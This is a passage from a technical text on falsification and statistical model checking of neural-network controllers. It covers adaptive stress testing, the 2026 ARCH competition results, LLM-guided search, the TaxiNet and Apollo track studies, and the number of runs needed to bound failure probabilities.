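Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the step rewards ranks paths by their likelihood. The miss is a user-defined distance, such as how close the person and the vehicle came, and it gives the agent some guidance before it has found any failure. If R_E is far enough above the penalty for missing, the agent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for likelier ones. It gets no extra reward for a worse failure.

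Suppose walking speeds toward the warehouse vehicle follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. The log density is 3.22 higher at 0.8 metres per second than at 1.5, so the slower walk is about 25 times as likely. Both runs violate the requirement, and adaptive stress testing ranks the slower one higher even though its robustness is closer to zero.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. They had the software only as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, so their agent chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds from the start returns the simulation to any earlier point. A second version of the method runs a new system and an old one in side-by-side simulators and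 searches for a likely path on which only the new one fails. This is useful before replacing a system that already works.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies the same scheme to a car approaching a crosswalk, a case close to the warehouse. The agent controls the pedestrian's motion and the noise in the car's sensors. The paper gives two reasons for wanting the most likely failure. That failure reveals a way the system can fail, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure.

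The bound applies to each failing path separately, so a million unlikely paths can still add up to a large risk. It also holds only if the search found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues themselves warn that the method can settle on a local optimum and needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part in the 2026 ARCH falsification category. Each team ran its tool ten times on every requirement it chose to attempt, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. Uniform random search served as the baseline. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, and the entries are indeed hard to compare:

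- The ATheNA team wrote a separate search hint for every requirement after reverse-engineering the models.
- CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations.
- ConBO-LS shared one budget of 1,500 among all the requirements for a model, and its figures date from 2025.

The results still give some evidence of when a guided search is worth using. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded on inputs with a fixed, step-shaped format, with the average number of simulations in the successful attempts in brackets.

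| Tool | Speed limit | Fourth gear | Magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0 | 10 (48) | 10 (277) |
| ATheNA, simulated annealing with hints | 0 | 10 (119) | 10 (53) |
| ForeSee, tree search over the formula | 8 (473) | 10 (40) | 10 (127) |
| ConBO-LS, Bayesian optimisation | 5 (1,132) | 10 (37) | 10 (76) |
| CRLFal, reinforcement learning | 10 (31) | 10 (23) | not reported |
| GLLMPro, language model | 10 (1) | 10 (161) | 10 (158) |

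The speed limit, which the competition calls AT1, requires a car with an automatic transmission to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The tester controls the throttle and brake. In all ten attempts, random search failed to find a run that broke the limit.

Simulations of the same car with smooth inputs by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest why. Full throttle throughout, with no braking, brought the car to 120.2, only 0.2 over the limit. When they released the throttle partway through the run, it peaked at 119.6 within the 20 seconds. The failing inputs occupy a small part of the input space, and random values for several control points rarely all fall within it.

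ATheNA's hint for this requirement was to raise the lowest throttle value and reduce the highest brake value. The hint was correct, but simulated annealing did not get close enough to the corner in 1,500 runs.

Random search broke the requirement every time on the levitating magnet from the previous section, which has a neural-network controller. It needed 277 simulations on average, which implies that roughly one random input in 280 is a counterexample. ATheNA needed about a fifth as many simulations, although the organisers' checker did not confirm its results on this model. The difference matters if a simulation takes an hour, but hardly at all if it takes a second.

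The controller violates this requirement on inputs that are not especially rare, so finding a violation is little evidence that a search method is good.

One requirement is not enough to judge the tools by. The fourth-gear column uses the same car as the speed limit, but there random search beat two of the five guided tools.

### A language model as the optimiser

GLLMPro replaces the optimiser with GPT-5. The system under test contains no language, and GPT-5 only proposes numbers. Its prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier runs. GPT-5 replies with up to eight candidate inputs. A filter discards any that are malformed, out of range or already tried, and the simulator runs the rest. Since the simulator and the monitor determine whether a run breaks the requirement, a poor suggestion wastes a run but cannot produce a false counterexample.

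GLLMPro found a counterexample to the speed limit requirement in its first simulation in all ten attempts. A numerical optimiser could do this only by luck, since it has no information before its first run. The team kept the benchmark's original signal names, so GPT-5 received the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed".

The model's first guess may have been perfect because it used the common knowledge that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. Or the model may have seen this benchmark in training, perhaps with inputs that break it, since the car model has been public since 2015. The second explanation is an inference from the setup, and nobody has demonstrated it.

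Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran a related experiment with their own similar tool, LLM-Falsifier. They first gave a small model, GPT-5 nano, only numbered inputs and their scores. It needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt also included the signal names and the formula, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average.

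Most of the advantage thus comes from the words, but they could trigger either kind of knowledge. In the same study, an open model's reasoning text suggests that it drew on ordinary physics: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

GLLMPro's other results are also hard to explain by memorisation. The fourth-gear requirement is just as public, yet GLLMPro took more than three times as many simulations as random search there. Common knowledge about cars helps less with this requirement, because the input has to make the car shift into fourth gear and out again within 2.5 seconds. These results don't rule out that GPT-5 remembers the easiest case. An unpublished car model with equally plain signal names would be a better test.

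LLM-Falsifier's results are also uneven across a wider set of requirements. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared it with the 2025 competition results on 21 requirements, using inputs in a freer format. It came first or tied for first on 14, and on six of those it needed only one simulation in every attempt. On the magnet, it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while random search succeeded every time, after 39 simulations on average. LLM-Falsifier's cap of 100 simulations can't account for much of the difference.

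The magnet's signals are named for a requested position and an actual one, and these names don't indicate which sequence of requests will unsettle the magnet. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues likewise expect their method to work best where the names carry causal information.

The method is also slow. With the larger model from the main comparison, one iteration on the car took 82 seconds on average, so the method makes most sense when the simulations themselves take a long time.

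For a learned controller, this suggests using a language model for the first few dozen runs and a numerical optimiser afterwards. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues propose a similar combination as future work.

### When the search finds nothing

One of the competition's models is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. The tester may vary a single input between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. In 2026, no tool that reported a result found a run that violated this requirement, in either input format. These tools included Part-X, which adds probability bounds to its search.

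An engineer with only these results might wrongly conclude that the controller was sound. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the same model and formula in which a tool called FReaK found a counterexample in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter in 2026.

FReaK is a surrogate method that fits a linear model to recorded runs, computes every state the model can reach, and uses a solver to pick the least robust path through those states. The other tools that reported on the condenser in 2025 all failed. FReaK used 45 of the 1,500 simulations that the rules allowed, so the difference probably lies in how it searches and not in how much effort it spent.

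A failed search therefore shows only that this optimiser, with this input format and this budget, found no violation. More runs of the same kind strengthen that claim only slightly if the method cannot find the failures that exist. To say more, the tester needs an argument about the untried inputs, such as a coverage argument that the runs came close to every possible input and that robustness cannot change much in between. For the warehouse vehicle's 1,200 numbers, no practical number of runs would come close to every input.

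It could also be an argument from probability, where plain random search has an advantage over the cleverer methods. On the speed limit, random search tried 10 × 1,500 = 15,000 inputs without a failure. If these were independent draws, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one input in 5,000 breaks the requirement. GLLMPro found a counterexample on its first run, which is compatible with this bound because the bound only limits how common failures are.

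A guided search gives no such figure, because each input depends on earlier scores. If simulated annealing had found no violation in 1,500 runs of the warehouse vehicle, the engineer could report only that result, along with the conditions that the person changed speed only once and the sensor was always exact.

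## What specification testing has found in neural-network controllers

Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, built the first public benchmark for comparing learned controllers with conventional ones on industrial models. It has nine Simulink models, including a cruise control, a parking system, a chemical reactor and a wind turbine, each with a conventional controller. They used reinforcement learning to train up to four replacement controllers per model, 23 in all, and wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic.

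### Learned and conventional controllers on the same machines

Testing on 100 random inputs revealed little, since for every model at least one controller met the main safety requirement on all of them. Song and colleagues then ran four falsification algorithms, with 30 attempts per controller and up to 300 simulations per attempt. For eight of the nine conventional controllers, at least one algorithm found a violation, compared with only 11 of the 23 learned controllers.

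They conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. But the 12 controllers in which testing found no failure could also be safe. On the benchmark's companion page, *RQ2*, they take the steam condenser results as a sign that the learned controllers there are better than the conventional one. Nobody knew beforehand which controllers had failures to find, so the totals cannot show whether the methods missed failures or there were none to find.

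The results for one model point to a weakness in the searches. An engine controller must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 20 percent of its target for 30 seconds. The table shows how many of 30 attempts broke this requirement. The reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO, A2C and DDPG each produced one controller.

| Controller | Nelder-Mead | Evolution strategy | Simulated annealing | SOAR (Bayesian-style search) |
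|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Learned, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, A2C | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two algorithms broke the conventional controller, but no algorithm broke both it and a learned controller. An engineer who kept using simulated annealing because it had worked on the conventional controller would have found no failures in the PPO controller, which Nelder-Mead broke every time. None of the 120 attempts broke the DDPG controller, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because half of the algorithms missed every failure in the other two learned controllers.

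Song and colleagues also combined learned and conventional controllers. They recommend switching between the two according to the machine's state, for example using one to recover from a large error and the other to hold steady. Switching did not help in the chemical reactor, where the testing algorithms made the switching controller violate its specification in up to 11 of 30 attempts but never did so with any of the three learned controllers on their own.

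### Failures that a standard tool missed

A fairer test of a search method uses controllers that are known to fail. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) started with 15 learned controllers and excluded seven that had never violated their requirements in earlier experiments. On the remaining eight, they compared their tool, Synthify, with PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool that uses simulated annealing.

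Shi and colleagues gave each tool 50 trials per controller and repeated the whole experiment ten times. Synthify found a violation in every trial. PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5 percent of trials on average. It found none for three controllers, although Synthify found violations in all three: one that balances a pendulum, one that keeps a car in its lane and one that drives a line of eight cars.

Synthify differs from the standard tool in two ways. First, it writes a short program of one or a few linear rules that imitates the neural network, and searches for violations with this proxy in the network's place, leaving the rest of the simulation unchanged. It then replays each violation with the real network. If the violation disappears, Synthify uses that input to correct the proxy. It made about two such corrections per controller.

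The second difference is how Synthify handles requirements with many parts. The line of eight cars has 30 separate limits, and a search that lowers the robustness of the whole requirement tends to keep finding the easiest violation. Synthify instead tries to violate one limit at a time, usually chosen at random. Its violations covered 83.9 percent of the limits on average, against 35.3 percent for PSY-TaLiRo. Without this sampling step, Synthify still found a violation in every trial, but its coverage fell to 46 percent.

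Shi and colleagues expected the proxy to save time, and it did. On the five controllers in which both tools found violations, Synthify took 2.6 seconds per violation, compared with 33.2 for the other tool. But removing the proxy also cut the success rate to 51.7 percent with the same number of trials, which speed alone cannot explain. Perhaps the robustness score changes more smoothly with linear rules than with a network, so simulated annealing gets stuck less often.

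These controllers take lists of numbers as input, such as angles and distances. Shi and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is handling images and video, because a linear rule over thousands of pixels has far too many coefficients to fit.

### When the input is a picture

There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Almost all of them are noise that no camera would record, so a search through pixels would mostly test inputs that don't matter.

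Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, split the problem in two. Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking and a stopped vehicle ahead. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, a neural network looks at camera images and reports whether there is a vehicle. The requirement is that the cars never collide. The method works as follows:

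1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and find which starting speeds and distances are safe.
2. Do the same with an imaginary network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe in step 1 but unsafe in step 2. In this "region of uncertainty", the network's answer can decide whether the cars collide.
4. Search for images that the real network misclassifies, using only scenes that belong to this region.
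5. Run the whole system with those images and check the requirement.

The first two steps involve no images. For the fourth, Dreossi and colleagues describe each scene by the sideways position of the vehicle ahead, its distance, and the brightness of the picture. A program turns these three numbers into an image. They sampled 1,000 scenes and found that AlexNet, an image classifier, often missed vehicles in the middle of the road.

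Some of these mistakes caused crashes. At a starting speed of 27 miles per hour and a distance of 45 metres, a dim picture of a vehicle in the middle of the road gave a robustness of −23.86. Moving the vehicle to the right-hand side of the picture raised the robustness to 9.09, because AlexNet then recognised the vehicle. Other mistakes were harmless, although an ordinary accuracy score would count them the same as those that caused crashes. For example, a second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, but the car ignores the camera at that distance and relies on radar.

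The split could cause the search to miss a crash, which matters if the search finds nothing. A network that alternates between right and wrong answers might cause a crash that neither imaginary network causes, and step 3 would then discard the starting conditions that lead to it. Step 3 also requires the network to have only two possible answers, so that "always wrong" has a single meaning. A vision-language model that describes the road in a sentence can be wrong in many ways.

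### Declaring the scenes in Scenic

Three numbers were enough for one vehicle on one road. For richer scenes, testers can use Scenic, a programming language for describing a range of scenes and how likely each one is. A Scenic program for the warehouse vehicle might look like this, in the syntax of 2020:

```
ego = Vehicle at 0 @ 0
Person at (-1, 1) @ (10, 20),
    with startDelay (0, 5),
    with walkSpeed (0, 1.5)
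```

Each pair in brackets is a range from which a value is drawn at random, with every value equally likely. The person starts between 10 and 20 metres down the aisle, up to a metre to either side, then waits up to five seconds before walking. The program contains both the ranges needed for falsification and the probabilities needed for statistical model checking. A companion toolkit, VerifAI, draws scenes from the program, runs them in a simulator, computes the robustness and records everything in a table. It can also let an optimiser choose some of the values.

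Languages for describing driving scenarios are still developing. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) combines one of the newer ones, OpenSCENARIO DSL, with logic programming, motion planning and runtime monitoring.

### An aircraft that lost the centreline

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing supplied the network but did not say which images it was trained on, so the testers at Berkeley did not know where to expect gaps in the training data.

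The Scenic program varied the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of it in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run:

```
F[0,10] G (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5)
```

In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2 percent of the time, and in 9.1 percent of runs the aircraft left the runway. These failures were common enough to find without an optimiser. Fremont and colleagues also explained the failures, which is the more useful part of their study.

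The testers plotted robustness against each condition they had varied. Performance was poor in the early morning, when the light was dim, and around 1,400 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, which was surprising because the pictures were bright. The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the camera's view shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

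They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the failed tests. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering rule.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on different sets of images, keeping the number of images the same:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
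|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes at the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came with the network in the second row, which trained on the same range of conditions that the test covered and used no counterexamples. Information about where the failures occurred added a few percentage points, and the network in the last row did worse than the previous two on the rest of the runway.

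Adding failures to an existing training set worked even less well. Fremont and colleagues continued training the network that had scored 82 percent, using 20 percent more images. Extra random scenes raised its score to 85 percent, scenes concentrated on known failures left it at 82, and extra images of the crossing lowered it to 73. Engineers can use a counterexample to see what is wrong, but training on it can damage behaviour that was previously correct, so they have to rerun the whole test after each change.

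### Small changes to the pixels

A scene description can omit the conditions that cause a failure, as TaxiNet's omitted puddles and skid marks. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead let the search alter the image itself. They trained their own small network for the same kind of taxiing task. It reads an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image once a second.

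This network passed its ordinary tests. In 400 random runs, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. These runs were easier than TaxiNet's, with starting positions within 5 metres of the centreline and times between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., so they don't show that it was the better network.

Adaptive stress testing, the search for the most likely failure described in the previous section, did not work when it had to choose 128 pixel values at every step. Julian and colleagues had it choose a single number instead. The number's size set the largest change allowed to any pixel, and its sign set the direction of steering. The verification tool Marabou then calculated which image change within that limit would move the steering furthest in that direction.

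Changing pixel values by up to 0.027, on a scale of 0 to 1, never pushed the aircraft off the taxiway. Changes of 0.028 did so after 26 steps, and changes of 0.04 after 11. At 0.035, a constant push to the left did not force the aircraft off, but the search found that steering it right first and then sharply left did. Random noise of the same strength never moved it more than 5 metres from the centre, even when the testers tried 5,000 random patterns at each step and kept the most effective one.

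The altered pictures misled the network most easily as the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When Julian and colleagues replayed the same strategy from other starting points, only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the taxiway's edge.

It is less clear that these failures are likely. The probability model depends only on the size of the largest pixel change, so it gives a pattern calculated to mislead the network the same probability as harmless noise of the same size. Dirt on a lens would not produce the worst possible pattern in 26 consecutive images. Fremont and colleagues similarly stress that shadows and runway crossings, unlike changes to individual pixels, could easily occur in real operation.

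### Measuring what the network has exercised

All these searches score a run only by its observable behavior. Two runs of the warehouse vehicle can have the same robustness because both came equally close to a violation, even though the network dealt with a standing person in one and a retreating person in the other. A thousand good scores could therefore all come from variations of one situation.

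*FalsifAI* (2023) also looks inside the network, defining eight coverage criteria that measure how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have triggered. Some criteria track whether a neuron becomes active at all, and others track whether it stays active for a given time or how its activity changes between steps. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the tool keeps inputs that increase coverage, to reach unfamiliar behaviour, and then searches near them for lower robustness to find violations.

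Choosing the next input to increase coverage is sensible, but high coverage is poor evidence that a controller is safe. Coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where a test cannot reveal a bug in a line of code it never runs. A neural network has no equivalent of unexecuted lines, because every neuron computes something for every input.

Julian and colleagues' network has 32 neurons that are either on or off. A few pictures could switch each neuron on at least once and so score 100 percent on the simplest coverage criterion. But the neurons have 2³², or over four billion, possible on-off combinations, and each gives the network a different linear rule for steering. Some combinations may never occur, but no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of those that can. Although stricter criteria reduce this problem, nothing connects a score of 90 percent to a probability of failure.

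Synthify's coverage figure is easier to interpret than internal coverage because it counts limits that the controller has broken. Internal coverage also requires access to the network's activity at every step, which an engineer has for a controller trained in-house but usually not for a model that another company runs.

### From the simulator to a test track

In a second study, Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked whether failures in a simulator also happen to a real car (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). They built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California. The car ran a January 2019 version of Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated in the road, then walked on. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had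 to stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2 percent violated the requirement. The team chose seven of these test cases and replayed them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Verdict in the simulator | Track runs | Violations on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 test cases) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe (5 test cases) | 15 | 1 |

The simulator's unsafe verdict carried over in 5 of 8 runs (62.5 percent), and its safe verdict in 93.3 percent of runs. In one run the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. The tests that the simulator marked unsafe were clearly more dangerous, but the percentages are rough because all eight unsafe runs repeat the same two test cases. Even if the runs were independent, 5 out of 8 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent.

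The only safe case that failed on the track had kept the car 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in the simulator, a margin of 3.35 metres. One of the two cases that the team had labelled robustly safe had a smaller margin, 2.95 metres, and never failed on the track. The case that failed had looked marginal because its settings were close to those of known failures. Engineers choosing what to test on a real machine should therefore consider neighbouring test cases as well as the margin.

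Fremont and colleagues also measured the gap between simulation and track. They recorded the timing of four track runs and simulated each one again five times. The largest deviation between the real and simulated paths, in metres or seconds, ranged from about 5 to 11. A simulated verdict would be guaranteed to hold on the track if its margin were reliably larger than this deviation, but the largest margin among the seven test cases, 3.45 metres, was below the smallest deviation.

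The repeated simulations also differed from one another, by about 1 to 4 on the same scale, although their inputs were identical. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Because the same input can produce different traces, one passing run does not show that the system will always satisfy the specification on that input.

Track tests are too slow to close this gap alone. Setting up this one took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day. A tester can instead search for the smallest mismatch between the simulator and the real machine that would cause a violation. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) does this by varying the physics of the simulated machine, such as its mass or motor strength. An outer search proposes a small change, and an inner search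 looks for a violation under the changed physics. In the paper's example, a controller keeps a pole upright on a cart when each push has a force of 10 newtons, but drops it when the force is 20. If the smallest harmful change is within the simulator's error, simulations without violations are not a good reason to rely on the real machine.

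## Statistical model checking: bounding the probability of failure

TaxiNet met its requirement in 55.2 percent of some 4,000 random runs, and another 4,000 runs would have given a slightly different figure. Statistical model checking uses such a count to make a claim about the true probability of success, with a stated risk that the claim is wrong. Even the crudest method below places TaxiNet's true rate within about 2 percentage points of 55.2, with 95 percent confidence.

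Younes and Simmons proposed the approach in 2002, and Agha and Palmskog surveyed the field in 2018. The quantity to bound is a single probability:

```
p = P( the trace of f(x) violates φ ),   with x drawn from D
```

*D* is the input distribution. For the warehouse vehicle, it fixes how often the person starts at each distance, how often they walk at each speed and how often the sensor makes each error.

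The probability of failure also covers randomness inside the system. Many trained networks assign a probability to each action and then draw one according to those probabilities. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained such a network on a simplified version of the climbing game Crazy Climber. Its probability of ever colliding with a falling object was 0 when it always took its most probable action, but 1 when it drew its actions at random from the probabilities it had assigned. A tester therefore has to run the network exactly as it will run in use.

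Each run is then like a coin toss that gives "violation" with probability *p*. This requires every run to reach a verdict in finite time, which is always possible for an STL formula with time bounds. Without such bounds, the tester also needs a rule for when to stop a run. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) explains that guarantees are then much harder to get.

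### How many runs a claim needs

The tester chooses an error ε and a risk δ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs *n* after which the observed share of violations lies within ε of *p*, except with probability δ:

```
n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

For an error of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 3.69 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The number of runs doesn't depend on *p* or on the system, so a network with a million weights needs as many as a thermostat. But halving the error quadruples the number of runs. An error of 0.01 is far too coarse to check that a vehicle fails less than once in a thousand runs, and an error of 0.0005 takes about 7.4 million runs.

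Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses the exact binomial probabilities instead of a general inequality. Its upper end is the largest *p* that would produce the observed number of violations or fewer with probability at least δ/2, and its lower end is the smallest *p* that would produce that number or more with probability at least δ/2. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) that the interval needs at most 9,701 runs for the same error of 0.01.

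The difference is larger when failures are rare. If 12 of 10,000 warehouse runs break the requirement, Clopper and Pearson's interval runs from 0.62 to 2.1 violations per thousand runs, while the interval from Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0 to 14.8.

The interval in most introductory textbooks, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is worse than either for this purpose. After a series of runs with no violations, its width is zero, which puts the failure rate at exactly 0. A vehicle that fails on average once in a thousand runs has a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 runs and getting this result. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that many use this kind of approximation. Of the ten tools that choose the number of runs for a requested error, only two used a method with a proven guarantee.

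### Runs without a violation

A well-trained controller often passes every run. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. To claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand has a violation, the warehouse engineer needs 2,995 runs without one.

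If the plan allows one violation, the required number of runs rises to about 4,740. The engineer must choose between these plans in advance. Someone who sees one violation in the first 2,995 runs and then continues to 4,740 gives a bad vehicle two chances to pass. If the vehicle's probability of failure is exactly one in a thousand per run, this raises the risk of wrongly passing it from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent.

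Testing many networks and reporting the best one has a similar effect. If 20 networks each fail an average of three times in a thousand runs, each has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 runs without a failure, and the chance that at least one of them does is 64 percent. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the permitted risk among all the claims. Dividing a 5 percent risk among 20 networks leaves 0.25 percent for each, so showing that a network fails less than once in a thousand runs takes about 6,000 clean runs instead of 3,000.

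### Deciding while the runs come in

Budde and colleagues show that recomputing an interval after every run and stopping as soon as it is narrow enough breaks the guarantee, even when each interval is sound on its own, because the stopping time depends on the results. One remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies confidence sequences to statistical model checking.

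If the engineer only needs a yes or no, the sequential probability ratio test is usually cheaper. It compares two failure rates, one clearly acceptable (*p*₀) and one clearly unacceptable (*p*₁), and keeps a running score:

```
a run that passes adds    ln( (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) )
a violation adds          ln( p₁ / p₀ )
```

For the warehouse vehicle, let *p*₀ be 0.0005 and *p*₁ be 0.0015, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. A passing run then lowers the score by 0.001, and a violation raises it by 1.1. The test accepts the vehicle when the score falls to −2.94 and rejects it when the score rises to +2.94. A vehicle with no violations passes after 2,942 runs, and each violation postpones acceptance by about 1,100 runs. The test would reject a vehicle that had three violations in the first 350 runs. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error risks would need roughly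 10,500 runs.

In exchange, the engineer must accept an indifference region. If the true rate lies between 0.0005 and 0.0015, the test may return either answer and may take longer to finish.

### When a network makes the choices

Many formal models leave some decisions open. In a Markov decision process, for example, a decision-maker picks an action at each step, and the next state is then drawn at random with known probabilities. A violation has no single probability until the rule for picking actions is specified.

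Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, use the trained network to choose the actions. Their example is Racetrack, in which a car on a grid has to reach a goal without hitting a wall. At each step the network receives a description of the current state and returns an acceleration, which has a small probability of having no effect. Because the network chooses every action, the only remaining uncertainty is random, and ordinary statistical model checking can be applied without examining the network's internals.

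A good simulator would give the same failure rate for the warehouse vehicle, but with a formal model, a model checker can also calculate how well the best possible policy would do. Suppose people step out from behind racks so often that even the best policy breaks the requirement 0.8 times per thousand runs. A network with 1.0 violations per thousand is then nearly as good as possible, and the engineer should change the aisle rather than the training. According to Mazouni and colleagues, the method has already helped improve policies trained by reinforcement learning, but it needs a formal, executable model of the task.

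If such a model is small and has discrete states, sampling may be unnecessary. Gross and Spieker build every state that their network can reach and calculate the probability exactly, whatever the size of the network. In a grid world with one agent and two moving obstacles, this required 15,625 states and 22 minutes. The method does not handle continuous distances and speeds.

Installing the network settles only the vehicle's choices. If the engineer does not know how often people walk toward the vehicle, *w* also remains an open choice. According to D'Argenio and colleagues, many tools make such choices uniformly at random.

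This can be a bad model of a person. Someone who picks a new random speed ten times a second, anywhere from 1.5 metres per second toward the vehicle to 1.5 away from it, mostly jitters on the spot. Moving 2 metres closer in two seconds would be more than five standard deviations from the average. A network that fails only when someone walks steadily toward the vehicle would therefore look almost perfect.

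### How badly a run fails

Two vehicles can have the same failure rate, one run in a thousand, even though one is much more dangerous than the other. One fails by passing people at 0.55 metres per second, just over the limit, which gives a robustness of −0.05. The other fails by driving into them at full speed, which gives a robustness of −1.5.

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) therefore bounds the robustness itself, using two measures from finance. Value at risk at the 95 percent level is the robustness that 95 percent of runs meet or exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average robustness of the remaining 5 percent, so it separates the two vehicles if violations make up most of those runs. To bound this average, the tester must know how low the robustness of a run can be. This is easy for the warehouse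 vehicle, because its speed cannot exceed 2 metres per second and its robustness therefore never falls below −1.5.

To compute their bound on value at risk, the tester sorts the runs by robustness and takes the robustness of a run somewhat worse than the 5 percent mark, in case the sample is unrepresentative. With 10,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, this is the 164th worst run instead of the 500th.

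The allowance is too large for the far tail, where getting any bound at the 99 percent level would take about 140,000 runs. The zero-failure argument needs only 299 runs to show, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 99 percent of all runs have a robustness no lower than the worst of those 299.

Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that if every real trace stays within Δ of its simulated counterpart, the risk on the real machine exceeds the risk measured in the simulator by at most Δ. The bound is useful only if the simulator is more accurate than the one in the Californian track tests.

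Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next run rather than the whole distribution. If 999 past runs and one future run come from the same distribution, and every ordering of them is equally likely, then each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the worst. The future run therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of lower robustness than all the earlier ones, whatever the shape of the distribution.

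But the guarantee averages over the 999 past runs as well as the next one. A vehicle with 999 clean runs may still fail more than once in a thousand runs, because a less reliable vehicle can also get a clean record by chance. The zero-failure bound, which applies to the vehicle's own failure rate, is about three in a thousand.

### Rare failures

If the warehouse vehicle fails once in 100,000 runs, an engineer will probably see no violation in 10,000 runs. Two techniques make rare failures more frequent in the simulator and then correct the estimated failure probability to account for the increase.

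Importance sampling changes the input distribution. Suppose that in one run in a thousand the person suddenly turns toward the vehicle, and that the network fails in 1 percent of those runs and in no others. The engineer makes the person turn in half of all runs. Each such run is now 500 times as common as in the original distribution, so each violation counts as 1/500 of one. In 10,000 runs, the engineer can expect about 50 violations, which count as 0.1. Dividing by the 10,000 runs gives an estimated failure probability of one in 100,000. Plain sampling would need five million runs to produce as many violations.

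The correction requires knowing exactly how likely each disturbance is, and the new distribution must still cover every way of failing. If the network also fails when people stand still, but the engineer rarely simulates that, the few such violations would have very large weights. Most sets of simulations would contain none of them, so the estimate would look stable but be too low.

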